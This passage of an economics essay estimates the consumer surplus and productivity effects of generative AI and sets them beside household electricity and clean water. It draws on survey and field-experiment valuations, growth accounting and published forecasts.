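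Part of the gap comes from appliances, because electricity is worth little to a family that can plug in only a bulb and a phone charger. Some of the Kenyan families bought televisions and irons after connecting, but most added few kinds of appliances. American farm families got power in the decades after the late 1930s, when many could afford electric pumps, stoves and washing machines. Joshua Lewis's finding that infant deaths fell as power reached American farms may depend on those purchases, so it may not contradict the lack of any health effect in Kenya, where few families could buy such things. Fouquet's history of lighting also fits this explanation. At nineteenth-century income levels, British demand for light rose up to four times as fast as income, so light would have been worth a much smaller share of income to the poorest people.

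Lack of credit also limited what Kenyan families could offer. In a survey before the experiment, 58 percent said they would pay $171 for a connection if they had no deadline. Only 27 percent said they would if they had six weeks to find the money, close to the 24 percent who later did pay that price. Stated values averaged $447 per household without a deadline and $744 with a loan, which is about the cost per household of connecting everyone. But people easily overstate what they would pay when no money is at stake, and the families' answers about loans hardly varied with the total price.

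Families given free connections didn't need credit to connect, but the connections still had little effect on how they lived. Many may also have needed loans for appliances. Among families that had paid a reduced price, 29 percent said they had gone without basic goods to do so, and 19 percent had left school fees unpaid. Poverty, rather than a lack of loans, probably explains many of the refusals.

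The service was also poor. Households waited an average of 188 days for power after filing their paperwork. During the 14 months in which crews were making connections, about one community in five had a long transformer failure, and these blackouts lasted four months on average. Contractors also used about a fifth fewer poles than the plans called for, which suggests that some of the cost was waste or theft. Lee and colleagues calculated that the value of a connection would exceed its cost by $83 per household if all these problems disappeared, families could borrow, and incomes grew by 3 percent a year for 30 years.

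The two studies also measure different changes. Greenwood and Kopecky imagine taking all household electricity away from people whose homes are full of electrical goods. Lee and colleagues connected homes that already had some of the benefits of electric power. In such communities, the government had already connected many schools, clinics and markets, and 85 percent of the households without a subsidy owned mobile phones. A family that can charge its phone in town gains less from an outlet at home than it would lose if the whole country lost electricity.

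Researchers assessing AI face the same choice. They could ask what an office worker would pay for a chatbot subscription this month, or what people would lose if AI vanished after hospitals, schools and firms had reorganized around it. The first question resembles the Kenyan experiment and the second resembles Greenwood and Kopecky's calculation, so researchers would learn little about AI or electricity by comparing an answer to one question with an answer to the other.

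### Clean water at the door in Odisha

The best evidence on what people would pay for clean water comes from Odisha, one of India's poorest states. For *The Value of Clean Water*, Burlig, Jina and Sudarshan (2026) worked with Spring Health, a company that treats water in village plants and delivers it in sealed bottles. The experiment began with 120 villages and about 60,000 households, but the company lost a source of income early on, so it could complete the program in only 99 villages. Most families already had plenty of water from wells or taps, but much of it was unsafe to drink.

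In some villages, the researchers gave randomly chosen households discounts of 10, 50 or 90 percent on the usual price of 1.40 rupees a liter. In other villages, households could order up to 400 liters a month free. The table rebuilds the estimate of willingness to pay (WTP) from the average orders at each price. It values each additional liter at the midpoint between the price at which people bought it and the next higher price.

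| Price per liter | Average monthly orders | Value of the additional liters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 rupees | 3 liters | 4 rupees |
| 1.26 rupees | 23 liters | 27 rupees |
| 0.70 rupees | 37 liters | 14 rupees |
| 0.14 rupees | 235 liters | 83 rupees |
| Free | 280 liters | 3 rupees |
| Total | | 131 rupees |

Burlig and colleagues get an average of 132 rupees a month from the unrounded data, which is about $20 a year or 1.5 percent of a typical household's spending. Most of this comes from people who bought water at 0.14 rupees but not at 0.70, and the experiment tested no price in between. Depending on the highest price these people would have paid, the average could be anywhere from 68 to 196 rupees.

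In a third group of villages, the researchers measured willingness to accept (WTA). Households could again order up to 400 liters of free water a month, but they received cash for every bottle they did not order. Some were offered the full 1.40 rupees a liter, and more than 90 percent of these households still ordered water. Only about 1 percent of households bought any when they had to pay that price. By ordering about 300 liters, the average household gave up 420 rupees a month, or roughly $60 a year. Its true WTA could be much higher, because orders did not fall even at the largest payment.

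The choice between willingness to pay and willingness to accept therefore changes the value of the same water at least threefold. Burlig and colleagues think the main reason for the gap may be the lack of a good substitute. Many families dislike the taste of chlorine, and branded bottled water costs more than three times Spring Health's usual price. Of the other explanations they checked, distrust of the cash offer seems unlikely, since households did not change their orders after the first payments arrived. Habit can't explain the gap, because a household that did nothing got the cash.

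Shortage of cash is another possible reason. The typical family said it could spend no more than 500 rupees the next day without borrowing, so a monthly water bill of 420 rupees would use up nearly all of it. The cash for unused bottles arrived later, and often less than once a month. A family might refuse money that it would receive weeks later but be unable to pay the same amount now. Burlig and colleagues doubt this explanation, because a family short of cash should also be eager to take the payment, but they accept that paying may be harder than giving up a rebate.

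Surveys of free digital services usually measure willingness to accept (WTA), so the comparable figure for clean water in Odisha is at least $60 a year. Using $20 instead would overstate the gains from AI relative to those from clean water.

### Why earlier estimates were so low

Earlier studies had suggested that poor families place hardly any value on clean water. In rural Kenya, Michael Kremer and other researchers observed how much farther people would walk to a spring protected against contamination. From the value of the extra time, they inferred a willingness to pay of $4.44 a year in 2023 dollars. An experiment in Zambia implied that people would pay only about 11 cents for enough chlorine solution to treat a month's supply of water, about a fourteenth of the value in Odisha.

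The low figures partly reflect the trouble of getting clean water. A protected spring may be a longer walk away, and people who use chlorine have to remember to add it and put up with the taste. If clean water is worth $20 a year to a family, but they would give up $18 to avoid the trouble of treating it, they will pay only $2 for the chlorine. Spring Health removed most of that trouble. Its treatment left no unpleasant taste, and in the researchers' taste tests every participant preferred its water to water treated with chlorine solution.

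The Odisha figures may have the opposite problem, because families were also paying for convenience. Free delivery saved them an average of 12.6 minutes a day collecting water, or a little over 6 hours a month. Dividing 132 rupees by those hours gives about 21 rupees an hour, so the time saved could alone account for a good part of the value.

### Why willingness to pay understates the health gain

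A family paying $20 a year would spend $100 on clean water during a child's first five years. Burlig and colleagues estimate that free delivery would have a net benefit of at least $1,821 per child if a year of healthy life is valued at local output per person. Health planners conventionally use that value, but even with a much lower one, the benefit would be well above what families would pay.

Poverty accounts for some of the difference. The typical household in the study spent 9,000 rupees a month in total, about $110, so a large water bill would mean less food or medicine. Richer households seemed willing to pay somewhat more than poorer ones, although that gap could be due to chance.

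Missing information probably matters too. People can notice a day of diarrhea, and households that drank the treated water reported less sickness and less missed work. The effect on deaths is much harder to see. If clean water lowers deaths before age five from 50 to 38 per 1,000, about one fewer child would die in a village with 100 young children, and nobody could tell which child the water had saved. Experience with the product did not make up for this, since households that received 100 free liters used them in the first month and afterward bought no more than anyone else.

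Parents also decide for their children, who have the most to gain. Families with a child under five were not clearly willing to pay more for clean water than other families, even though young children are the most likely to die from dirty water. Parents may not know how large the danger is, or may have more urgent uses for the money. Lee and colleagues raise the possibility that parents in Kenya who buy an electricity connection similarly may not consider how better light for studying could increase their children's later earnings. But the researchers found no improvement in test scores to support this.

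Neighbors benefit as well. A child who does not catch typhoid cannot pass it on to the family next door, but that family has no reason to help pay the first family's water bill. Suppose clean water costs $30 a year to supply to a household, and is worth $20 to that household and $15 to the people the household would otherwise infect. No household would buy the water at cost, although the village would gain $5 a year for every household that got it.

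According to its accounts, Spring Health comes close to covering its costs at 1.40 rupees a liter, but hardly anyone buys water at that price. Reaching nearly everyone would require a subsidy, and Burlig and colleagues estimate that free delivery would cost $71 to $226 for each DALY averted. The higher figure covers every household and includes the cost of building new plants, while the lower one assumes that the plants already exist and that only families with young children get free water.

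## Estimating the consumer surplus from AI

Many people pay nothing for chatbots, so their spending doesn't reflect what the tools are worth to them. Researchers instead measure users' willingness to accept (WTA), the amount they would have to be paid to give the tools up. The main estimate for AI comes from a survey that, unlike the experiment in Odisha, involved no real payments.

### One question and one random offer

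In March 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab surveyed about 1,900 American adults who use generative AI. It asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools "like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a single sum chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

One answer reveals little, since someone who accepts $50 might also have accepted $2. But more people accept as the offer rises, and the lab fitted a curve to the shares who did. It used a logit model, a standard formula for the probability of a yes-or-no answer:

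share who accept = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*α* + *β* ln *p*))

Here *p* is the offer, *α* sets how many people accept $1, and *β*, the slope, sets how quickly that number grows as the offer rises. The formula uses the logarithm of the offer because raising it from $1 to $10 persuades more people to accept than raising it from $491 to $500.

The median WTA, the offer that half of users would accept, was $11.48. The mean is the area under the curve that shows the share of users who refuse each offer. If the offer rises a dollar at a time, a user with a WTA of $30 refuses about 30 times, so adding up the shares who refuse at each step gives the average WTA. The mean was $124.50, almost 11 times the median, because a minority of users wanted hundreds of dollars.

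In principle, a total should use the mean. If nine people value AI at $10 and one values it at $1,000, they would lose $1,090 without it, while ten times the median is only $100. The lab therefore calculated

consumer surplus = $124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

The number of users comes from a separate survey, which found that 56 percent of adults used generative AI. The lab applied that share only to Americans aged 18 to 64, so the total leaves out older users. Multiplying by 12 assumes that a year without AI is 12 times as bad as a month, though the lab suspects it is worse than that. But *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) reports that people valued a year of Facebook at only about ten times as much as a month. With that ratio, the total for AI would be $144 billion.

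The answers differ between users in sensible ways. The median for regular users was about $37 a month higher than for infrequent ones, and using AI at work added about $9. Income made little difference, and neither did the number of tools a person used, perhaps because one chatbot can easily replace another. These patterns suggest that most people thought about the question, but the dollar amounts could still be wrong.

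### How fast the total is growing

For July 2025, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab estimates a mean valuation of $98 and a total of $116 billion, a rise of $56 billion in eight months. About $31 billion of the increase came from higher valuations among the original number of users, $19 billion from new users at the original valuation, and $5 billion from the rise in valuation applied to the new users.

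By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, but the lab's update that month reports that the average value per user had fallen slightly since March. All of the growth came from new users, whose arrival must have raised the number of users from 115 million to more than 122 million. New users may value AI less than those who started early, or the fall may be due to chance, since surveys of this size are imprecise. The same users would have lost much value in four months only if AI models had got worse or alternatives had improved.

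The earlier figures are also uncertain. The April 2026 paper gives two medians for 2025, $3.39 in its table of results and $2.27 in parts of the text. By March 2026, the median had more than tripled if the 2025 figure was $3.39, or grown fivefold if it was $2.27.

The date of the $98 mean is unclear too. Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, attributes it to a survey at the end of 2024 and multiplies it by 82 million users to get $97 billion for 2024. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the same total from a newspaper article by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson. The later paper attributes the $98 to July 2025 and multiplies it by 99 million users to get $116 billion. If both totals use the same survey, the increase comes only from the larger number of users.

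The highest offer in Collis's version was $400. If the $98 mean was also calculated with that limit, the later survey's mean was higher partly because it counted valuations up to $500. With a limit of $400, the fitted curve for March 2026 would give a mean of about $106, and the increase in value per user would be 8 percent instead of 27 percent.

### Adding free goods to GDP

The AI survey is part of a project to measure what its founders call GDP-B, where the "B" stands for benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose several versions. The simplest adds the value of free goods to GDP:

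GDP-B = GDP + (yearly WTA per user × number of users)

The GDP-B study used Facebook as an example. The median American user would have had to be paid about $506 to give it up for a year. With 202 million users in 2017, that adds $102 billion to a GDP of $19.4 trillion. Since Facebook did not exist in 2003, its whole value counts as growth. After adjusting for inflation, GDP-B grew by 29.5 percent between 2003 and 2017, compared with 28.8 percent for ordinary GDP, so Facebook added about 0.05 percentage points to growth each year. Assigning Facebook a high price for the time before it existed raises that estimate to 0.11 points.

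The same method can be applied to AI, using Axios's (2026) figure of $30 trillion for the American economy. The $56 billion increase in AI's surplus between July 2025 and March 2026 equals 0.19 percent of GDP, which makes AI look far more important than Facebook. But the AI total uses the mean, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the median for Facebook so that a few extreme answers would not dominate. Using medians for both, AI's total rises from $4 billion to $16 billion, an increase of only 0.04 percent of GDP, which is close to the lower estimate for Facebook.

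### How the $500 limit determines the total

The lab's total for March 2026 counts no valuation above $500 a month. To find out how much this matters, an assessor needs the slope of the fitted curve, which the median and mean are enough to recover. With a median of $11.48, the formula becomes

share who refuse = 1 / (1 + (*p* / 11.48)^*β*)

The area under this curve up to $500 equals $124.50 when *β* is about 0.41. In the lab's regressions, the share who accept rises by 8 or 9 percentage points each time the offer becomes 2.7 times as large, which implies nearly the same slope.

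A slope below 1 means that the mean is infinite unless someone sets a limit. At high offers, doubling the offer reduces the share who refuse by only about a quarter. The range from $500 to $1,000 is twice as wide as the range from $250 to $500, and the curve is about three-quarters as high, so it adds roughly one and a half times as much area. The range from $1,000 to $2,000 adds still more, as does each doubling after it. The table shows the mean and the total for different limits, with the number of users unchanged.

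| Highest monthly valuation counted | Mean per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $38 | $53 billion |
| $500, as published | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $201 | $279 billion |
| $5,000 | $590 | $810 billion |

The lab calls its limit conservative, and some users may indeed value AI at more than $500. A programmer who would lose a contract without AI might refuse $5,000. But nobody in the survey received an offer above $500, so the larger totals come entirely from the formula. Even at $500 the formula seems to fit poorly, since it implies that 17 or 18 percent of users would refuse and the lab reports that 12 percent did. Some of the area under the curve just below $500 may therefore come from the curve's shape rather than from users' answers.

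Collis's figures for the earlier survey show that the mean depends heavily on a few points. When offered $1, 56 percent of users preferred to keep AI, compared with 28 percent at both $55 and $150 and 12 percent at $400. Joining all seven of his points with straight lines gives an average of about $98, the same as the published mean. Half of that average comes from the range between $150 and $400, where the survey made no offers.

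Careless survey answers affect the mean much more than the median. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni (2017), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, tested this by replacing some answers in a Facebook survey with random ones. The median hardly moved, but the demand curve became flatter, which biased any estimate based on the area beneath it, so they reported only medians.

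If a tenth of the respondents to the AI survey had answered at random, half of that group would have refused $500, contributing $25 to the mean and about $35 billion to the total. Few respondents seem to have been so careless, since fewer than 0.3 percent failed an attention check and none claimed to use an AI tool that the researchers had made up. But people can pay attention to a question and still give little thought to what a month without AI would be like.

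### When nothing is at stake

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges it as a possible problem, since nobody in the AI survey gave up a chatbot or received a payment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this bias directly in their Facebook study. In 2016 they asked about 3,000 users whether they would leave Facebook for a month for a sum of money. They told half of the users, chosen at random, that they would carry out the choices of one person in every 200 and check that anyone they paid had stayed off the site. The median sum users required was $48.49 with real stakes and $13.80 without them, a ratio of 3.5. When the study was repeated in 2017, the medians were $37.76 and $9.18, a ratio of 4.1.

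The two groups gave almost the same answers to an offer of $1, but people accepted higher offers more readily when they did not have to give up Facebook for the next month. If chatbot users behave the same way, the AI survey understates what the tools are worth to them. Multiplying the median of $11.48 by 3.5 gives about $40 a month.

If the whole curve moves so that its median is 3.5 times as high, with the same slope and $500 limit, the mean rises to about $176 and the total rises from $172 billion to $244 billion. The total should not be multiplied by 3.5 because the limit still applies. Removing the limit would raise the total further, but there are no data to estimate by how much.

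There are also reasons not to rely on the ratio of 3.5. Both medians are imprecise, and the reported margins of error are consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 2 to 6. Facebook is also a different kind of product from ChatGPT. A person who leaves Facebook for a month misses news from friends, a loss that may be hard to imagine in advance, while someone who leaves ChatGPT can still use a search engine or ask a colleague.

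The lab argues that changes over time are more reliable than levels, because the bias should be similar in each survey. The Facebook results give this some support, since the median fell between 2016 and 2017 both with real stakes (by about a fifth) and without them (by about a third). But the sizes of the two declines differed enough that a measured change of a few percent in the value of AI would be weak evidence of a real change.

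Researchers can attach real stakes to people's valuations of AI by selling access to it. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalized chatbots, participants talked with four AI assistants and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Participants who had bid at least the cost of the service received access at cost, and the others received nothing. Since a bid could not change the price, nobody could gain by bidding more or less than the subscription was worth to them.

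Such bids measure willingness to pay (WTP) for one assistant while others remain available for free, so they should be far lower than the WTA for losing all of them. Paying people to give up every AI tool would be closer to the lab's question, but compliance would be hard to enforce. Facebook let the researchers see when a participant had last been online, whereas no single company could confirm that someone had avoided every chatbot on every device for a month.

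### AI beside computers, electricity and clean water

An assessor can compare AI with earlier technologies by stating its surplus as a share of consumption. American consumers buy roughly two-thirds of the country's output, or about $20 trillion a year, nearly $60,000 per person. The table compares the AI figures with the results from Greenwood and Kopecky's model and with the smallest average payment that the Odisha families turned down.

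| | Value per year | Share of yearly consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, United States, 2026 | $183 billion | 0.9% |
| Personal computers, United States, 2004 | – | 2.2% |
| Household electricity, United States, 2006 | – | 92% |
| Generative AI, average American user, 2026 | $1,494 | 2.5% |
| Clean water, average household in Odisha | at least $60 | at least 4.7% |

On these figures, AI is worth less than half as much as computers and about a hundredth as much as electricity. But the AI survey could not have produced a figure as high as the 92 percent for electricity, because its offers stopped at $500 a month. Even if all 115 million users had refused every offer, the total would have been $692 billion, or about 3.5 percent of consumption. Greenwood and Kopecky's model has no such limit. The straight-line estimate for electricity, about 2 percent, is only roughly twice the figure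 for AI.

The technologies also differ in age. The computer estimate is for 2004, 27 years after the Apple II went on sale. ChatGPT was less than four years old in July 2026. A fairer comparison would use the value of computers in about 1981, when few households had one.

Whether AI is worth more than clean water in Odisha depends on whether value is measured in dollars or as a share of spending. The average American user would want about 25 times as many dollars to give up AI as the average Odisha household turned down to keep its clean water. As a share of spending, clean water is worth at least 1.9 times as much as AI. The median AI user values it at $138 a year, or about 0.2 percent of consumption.

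Several differences between the studies affect this result, though not all in the same direction. The $60 is a minimum based on real payments. The Odisha families would have lost only a delivery of treated water and could still have drunk from a well, while the AI users imagined losing every chatbot. The water also served a whole family, including children, whereas the AI figure is for one adult. Finally, the AI average covers only users, and spreading it over all Americans lowers AI's share of consumption from 2.5 to 0.9 percent.

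A single survey that covers all three goods avoids many of these problems. In *GDP-B*, a talk at an economics conference, Brynjolfsson (2025) presented early results from a survey of some 33,000 Americans on about 250 goods and services. Home electricity and running water had the highest median valuations. ChatGPT's median was $25 a month, about the same as for eating bananas or going to museums. Forty-seven items had medians above $100, so the medians for electricity and running water were each more than four times ChatGPT's.

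The ranking is probably more reliable than the amounts. The survey's $25 for ChatGPT, from December 2024 and March 2025, is several times the $3.39 that the same group found for all AI tools together in a July 2025 survey. A user who would need $25 to give up ChatGPT should need at least as much to give up all AI tools, including ChatGPT. But the ranking comes from a survey of Americans, most of whom have never lived without running water, and it predates the much better models of late 2026.

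The same talk includes evidence that digital goods may be worth more relative to income in poorer countries. Across 13 countries, users' valuations of ten popular services, such as Google Search and WhatsApp, rose by 0.68 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. If AI follows this pattern, a user with an eighth of the average American's income would value it at about a quarter of the dollar amount the average American would, which is nearly twice as large a share of income. But the estimates cover people who were already online, and many of the families who gain most from clean water are not online.

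### What people keep when they give up their chatbots

The survey question covers the loss of AI tools that people open and use, but not of the AI built into other products, such as the summaries above search results and the software that answers customer service calls. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that people may not think of this built-in AI when they answer. They are even less likely to think of AI they never see, such as a bank's fraud detection or the program that warns a nurse about a patient in danger.

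The $183 billion estimate leaves out discoveries for a different reason. Suppose a woman knows that AI will help to find a drug in 2032 that saves her life. She should still leave the drug out of her answer, because giving up her own chatbot for a month, or even a year, would not delay it. The forecasts by the leaders of AI companies rest mainly on such discoveries, so the estimate is a weak test of those forecasts.

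The survey also misses benefits to people other than the respondents. American workers who use AI report that it saves them an average of 2.2 hours a week, or about 9.5 hours a month. The median WTA of $11.48 would value those hours at about $1.20 each, far below American wages. Only about half of the people in the survey use AI at work, but even for them the value would be roughly $2 an hour. It may be this low because employers receive most of the benefit, because workers overestimate the time they save, or because they gave too little thought to the hypothetical offer. Adding the value of time saved to the survey total would count part of the benefit twice, but using the survey alone may miss what employers and their customers gain.

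Each respondent also assumes that everyone else keeps AI. An engineer who gives up her tools for a month can still ask a colleague to run a question through his. If the whole country lost AI, nobody could do this for her, and firms that had reorganized around AI would have to hire and retrain people. The survey is therefore closer to the Kenyan experiment than to Greenwood and Kopecky's calculation. Adding up 115 million separate answers does not give the value of AI to a society that depends on it.

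### Products that users would rather nobody had

For some products, adding up individual answers gives too high a total. A person may want a product mainly to avoid being the only one without it. A student who quits a social media platform on her own may miss invitations and jokes, but she would miss much less if all her friends quit too.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with real incentives on college students who used TikTok or Instagram. Both platforms had a positive consumer surplus by the standard measure, which assumes that other people keep using the platform. The estimated welfare effect was negative once the researchers also counted the harm each platform does to people who are not on it. Many active users would not leave the platform on their own but preferred that it did not exist, a situation economists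 call a collective trap.

AI could create a similar trap wherever people compete. Suppose 100 people apply for the same job, and each pays $20 a month for a chatbot that polishes applications. Each would want $50 to give it up while the others kept it, because her application would then look worse than theirs. The survey would record a surplus of $5,000. But if all 100 gave it up, each would have about the same chance of getting the job as before and would save $20, so the group would be $2,000 better off.

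Most uses of AI are probably not like this. In the lab's survey, 83 percent of users looked for information and 55 percent wanted practical guidance, such as instructions or tutoring. A person who learns to fix a boiler does not make her neighbors worse off. Writing, which 54 percent of users mentioned, is more mixed because it includes job applications and schoolwork as well as letters to a landlord. Students may also feel they have to use AI because their classmates do.

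An assessor could ask chatbot users how much they would need to be paid to give up AI alone, as the existing survey does, and then how much they would need, or would pay, for everyone in their school, workplace or profession to give it up at the same time. If the second amount were higher, AI would be worth more than the survey total of $183 billion suggests, as it would be for an engineer who relies on her colleagues' tools. If some users would pay to have everyone stop, their part of the total would have to be subtracted instead of added.

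## Reading output, productivity and revenue figures

Much of the gain from electricity reached people through factories and lower prices, and much of the gain from AI may reach them the same way. Household surveys miss such gains, since a family that gave up power at home could still buy cheap shirts made in an electric-powered mill. Economists look for these gains in figures for the whole economy.

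### Electricity in the growth accounts

An economy can produce more because it has more machines, because people work more, or because it makes better use of both. Growth accounting separates these causes. Economists subtract the contributions of capital and labor from the growth of output and call the remainder growth in total factor productivity (TFP):

TFP growth = growth of output − *α* × growth of capital − (1 − *α*) × growth of labor

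Here *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose *α* is one-quarter, output and capital both grow by 4 percent, and labor grows by 2 percent. TFP then grows by 4 − 1 − 1.5, or 1.5 percent. Because TFP is a remainder, it includes every error in the other figures. If workers become better educated and a researcher counts only their hours, the effect of schooling will look like better technology.

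Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, corrected the American figures for schooling, among other things. This lowered estimated growth in total factor productivity (TFP) between 1899 and 1941 from 1.7 to 1.3 percent a year. They estimated that the electrical industries' own productivity gains, weighted by the industries' size, added 0.07 percentage points a year in the 1920s. They also found that TFP growth sped up more in industries that added more electric motors per hour of labor, and used this to estimate that electricity's benefit to other manufacturers added another 0.16 points. The total of 0.23 points a year was about 14 percent of all TFP growth in that decade.

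At that rate, electricity would have raised output by about 2.3 percent in ten years, which seems low given its reputation. The estimate leaves out the use of electricity at home and the output that factories gained simply by buying more machinery, which counts as capital. A comparison between industries would also miss any gain that electricity brought equally to all of them, however many motors they added. Bakker and his colleagues urge caution about the 0.16 points, since economists have no agreed way to measure such spillovers. But their other results also suggest that no single invention dominated. Over the whole period, shops and wholesalers, railroads and farms contributed most to TFP growth.

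### Why factories waited until the 1920s

American manufacturers' total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of combined capital and labor, grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. It then grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003). Devine (1983) found that steam engines provided about 80 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery around 1900, and that electric motors provided about 78 percent in 1929, 45 years after they were first used in a factory.

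The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to how factories used electric motors. At first, owners adopted "group drive", in which one motor turned a shaft that powered several machines through belts. This saved some energy, but the machines still had to stand in line, in a building strong enough to support the shaft. Few owners could justify scrapping a mill that still worked.

The larger gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-story buildings, so materials moved through the plant faster. Workers could alter one department without shutting down the rest. Cheaper power from regional utilities after about 1914 made the change more attractive, and the investment boom of the 1920s gave firms a reason to build new plants.

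David and Wright also credit a change in the labor market. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a cause that affected nearly all manufacturers, but both expensive labor and electricity fit that pattern. By Bakker and colleagues' figures, manufacturing contributed roughly 1.2 points a year to TFP growth in the 1920s, and the use of electric motors accounted for 0.16 points, about an eighth of that. David may therefore be right about the delay even if electricity caused a modest part of the surge.

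### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models such delays. When a firm adopts a general-purpose technology, its staff spend time learning, reorganizing and trying things that fail. This work creates lasting value, but national statistics mostly do not count it as output.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million a year and assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to $9.5 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent. Once the redesign is complete, the same staff produce $11 million a year. Measured productivity is now 10 percent above its starting level, although part of the increase is a return on the earlier redesign work. On a graph, the dip and rise look like the letter J. Statistics therefore understate productivity growth early on and overstate it later (Brynjolfsson,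 Rock and Syverson, 2021).

With the correction for computers and software, the researchers estimated that true American TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The widening gap means that official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period, more than electricity's whole contribution in the 1920s.

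The J-curve is hard to test while it is happening, because weak productivity growth is consistent with both a technology that will raise productivity later and one that never will. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in February 2026 that AI might have a J-curve effect, then added "Maybe not" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). An assessor could look directly for the hidden investment in retraining and reorganization. Brynjolfsson expects firms to invest $9 or $10 in this way for every dollar they spend on data centers and software, according to Wells (2026) in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Wells also reports that large technology companies were expected to spend at least $650 billion on AI in 2026. At nine to one, that would require nearly $6 trillion of hidden investment, about a fifth of a year's American output.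 If the ratio holds for data centers at all, firms would need many years to invest that much.

### Acemoglu's forecast

Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He used a short formula:

TFP gain = share of tasks that AI takes on × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of work, measured by its value, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all work. Early experiments suggested that AI cut labor costs by 27 percent. Labor is a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving was about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade. Allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn lowers the gain to less than 0.55 percent, the figure that Wells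 quotes.

The formula resembles Fogel's social saving, applied to the future, and it has a similar weakness. Suppose power was 3 percent of a factory's costs in 1900 and electric motors cut that cost by a third. The formula would predict a gain of 1 percent and leave out whatever the owner later gained by rearranging the machines. For AI, it omits new products and faster scientific discovery.

The inputs are also out of date. American workers reported in the second quarter of 2026 that AI was saving them 2.2 percent of all work hours. Multiplying that by labor's share of costs gives a productivity gain of about 1.2 percent, nearly double what Acemoglu expected by 2034. This assumes that workers judge the savings correctly and produce something in the hours they save. An assessor should not add this gain to the value of time saved.

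Other forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are slightly higher. Alexander Arnon of the University of Pennsylvania expected AI to raise productivity by 1.5 percent by 2035, according to Wells. Fortune also reported in February that the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, assumed 0.1 percentage points a year. The table converts these forecasts to yearly rates and compares them with electricity.

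| | Addition to yearly productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Electricity, United States, 1920s | 0.23 points |
| AI, Acemoglu's forecast | 0.07 points |
| AI, Congressional Budget Office | 0.10 points |
| AI, Arnon's forecast to 2035 | 0.15 points |

All three forecasts put AI's first decade below electricity's best decade, the 1920s. That is a demanding comparison because the 1920s came some 40 years after the first factory motors. At the other extreme, AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* cites scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek in which output grows by up to 18 percent a year. At that rate, output would be about five times as high after ten years. The forecasts differ mainly because economists disagree about which jobs AI can do, how far institutions will slow it down and whether it can automate invention.

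### The productivity figures for 2025

American output per hour rose 2.2 percent in 2025, compared with an average of about 1.4 percent a year over the previous decade. In February 2026, before the official figure came out, Brynjolfsson estimated the increase at 2.7 percent and argued that investments in AI were beginning to pay off. He based his argument on revised employment data, which showed that employers had added 181,000 jobs in 2025 instead of 584,000, while output kept growing. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* describes the same combination of brisk growth and about 15,000 new jobs a month as a puzzle that seems "at first glance" to support the optimists.

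AI could explain some of the extra 0.8 points, but probably not all of them. The time workers say AI saves them grew from 1.4 to 2.2 percent of work hours over 18 months, or by about half a point a year. If every saved hour had gone into producing more, AI would account for roughly two-thirds of the difference. But in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, described by Wells, 89 percent saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity. In March, the Atlanta Fed found more optimism among about 750 executives, but the gains they perceived were larger than those it measured from data such as revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

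The official figure is also sensitive to small changes in the data. The revision removed 403,000 jobs from a total of about 160 million, which by itself could raise measured productivity by up to a quarter of a percentage point. Other factors may also affect productivity. Two researchers at the Richmond Fed, for instance, argue that it depends more on workers' ages than on new technology.

One good year of productivity growth is therefore weak evidence that AI is having an effect, just as the slow years before it were weak evidence that it wasn't. A better test, already used for electric motors, would be to check whether productivity growth sped up most in the industries that use AI most. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed thought a boom may become clear "only in retrospect" if the present resembles the mid-1990s.

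### Falling prices and AI's output

Ordinary statistics have trouble with AI partly because its price falls so quickly. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, tracked the cheapest model available at each level of test performance. The price per token, a fragment of a word, fell by about 97 percent a year. Models also gave answers that were 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell by 94 percent, to about a sixteenth. Spending on the computing power that runs AI models rose about 2.4-fold in 2025, which means that

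growth in AI use = growth in spending / change in price ≈ 2.4 / (1/16) ≈ 39-fold

Someone who looked only at spending would see 2.4-fold growth and miss the rest, much as household budgets did not show the fall in the price of light.

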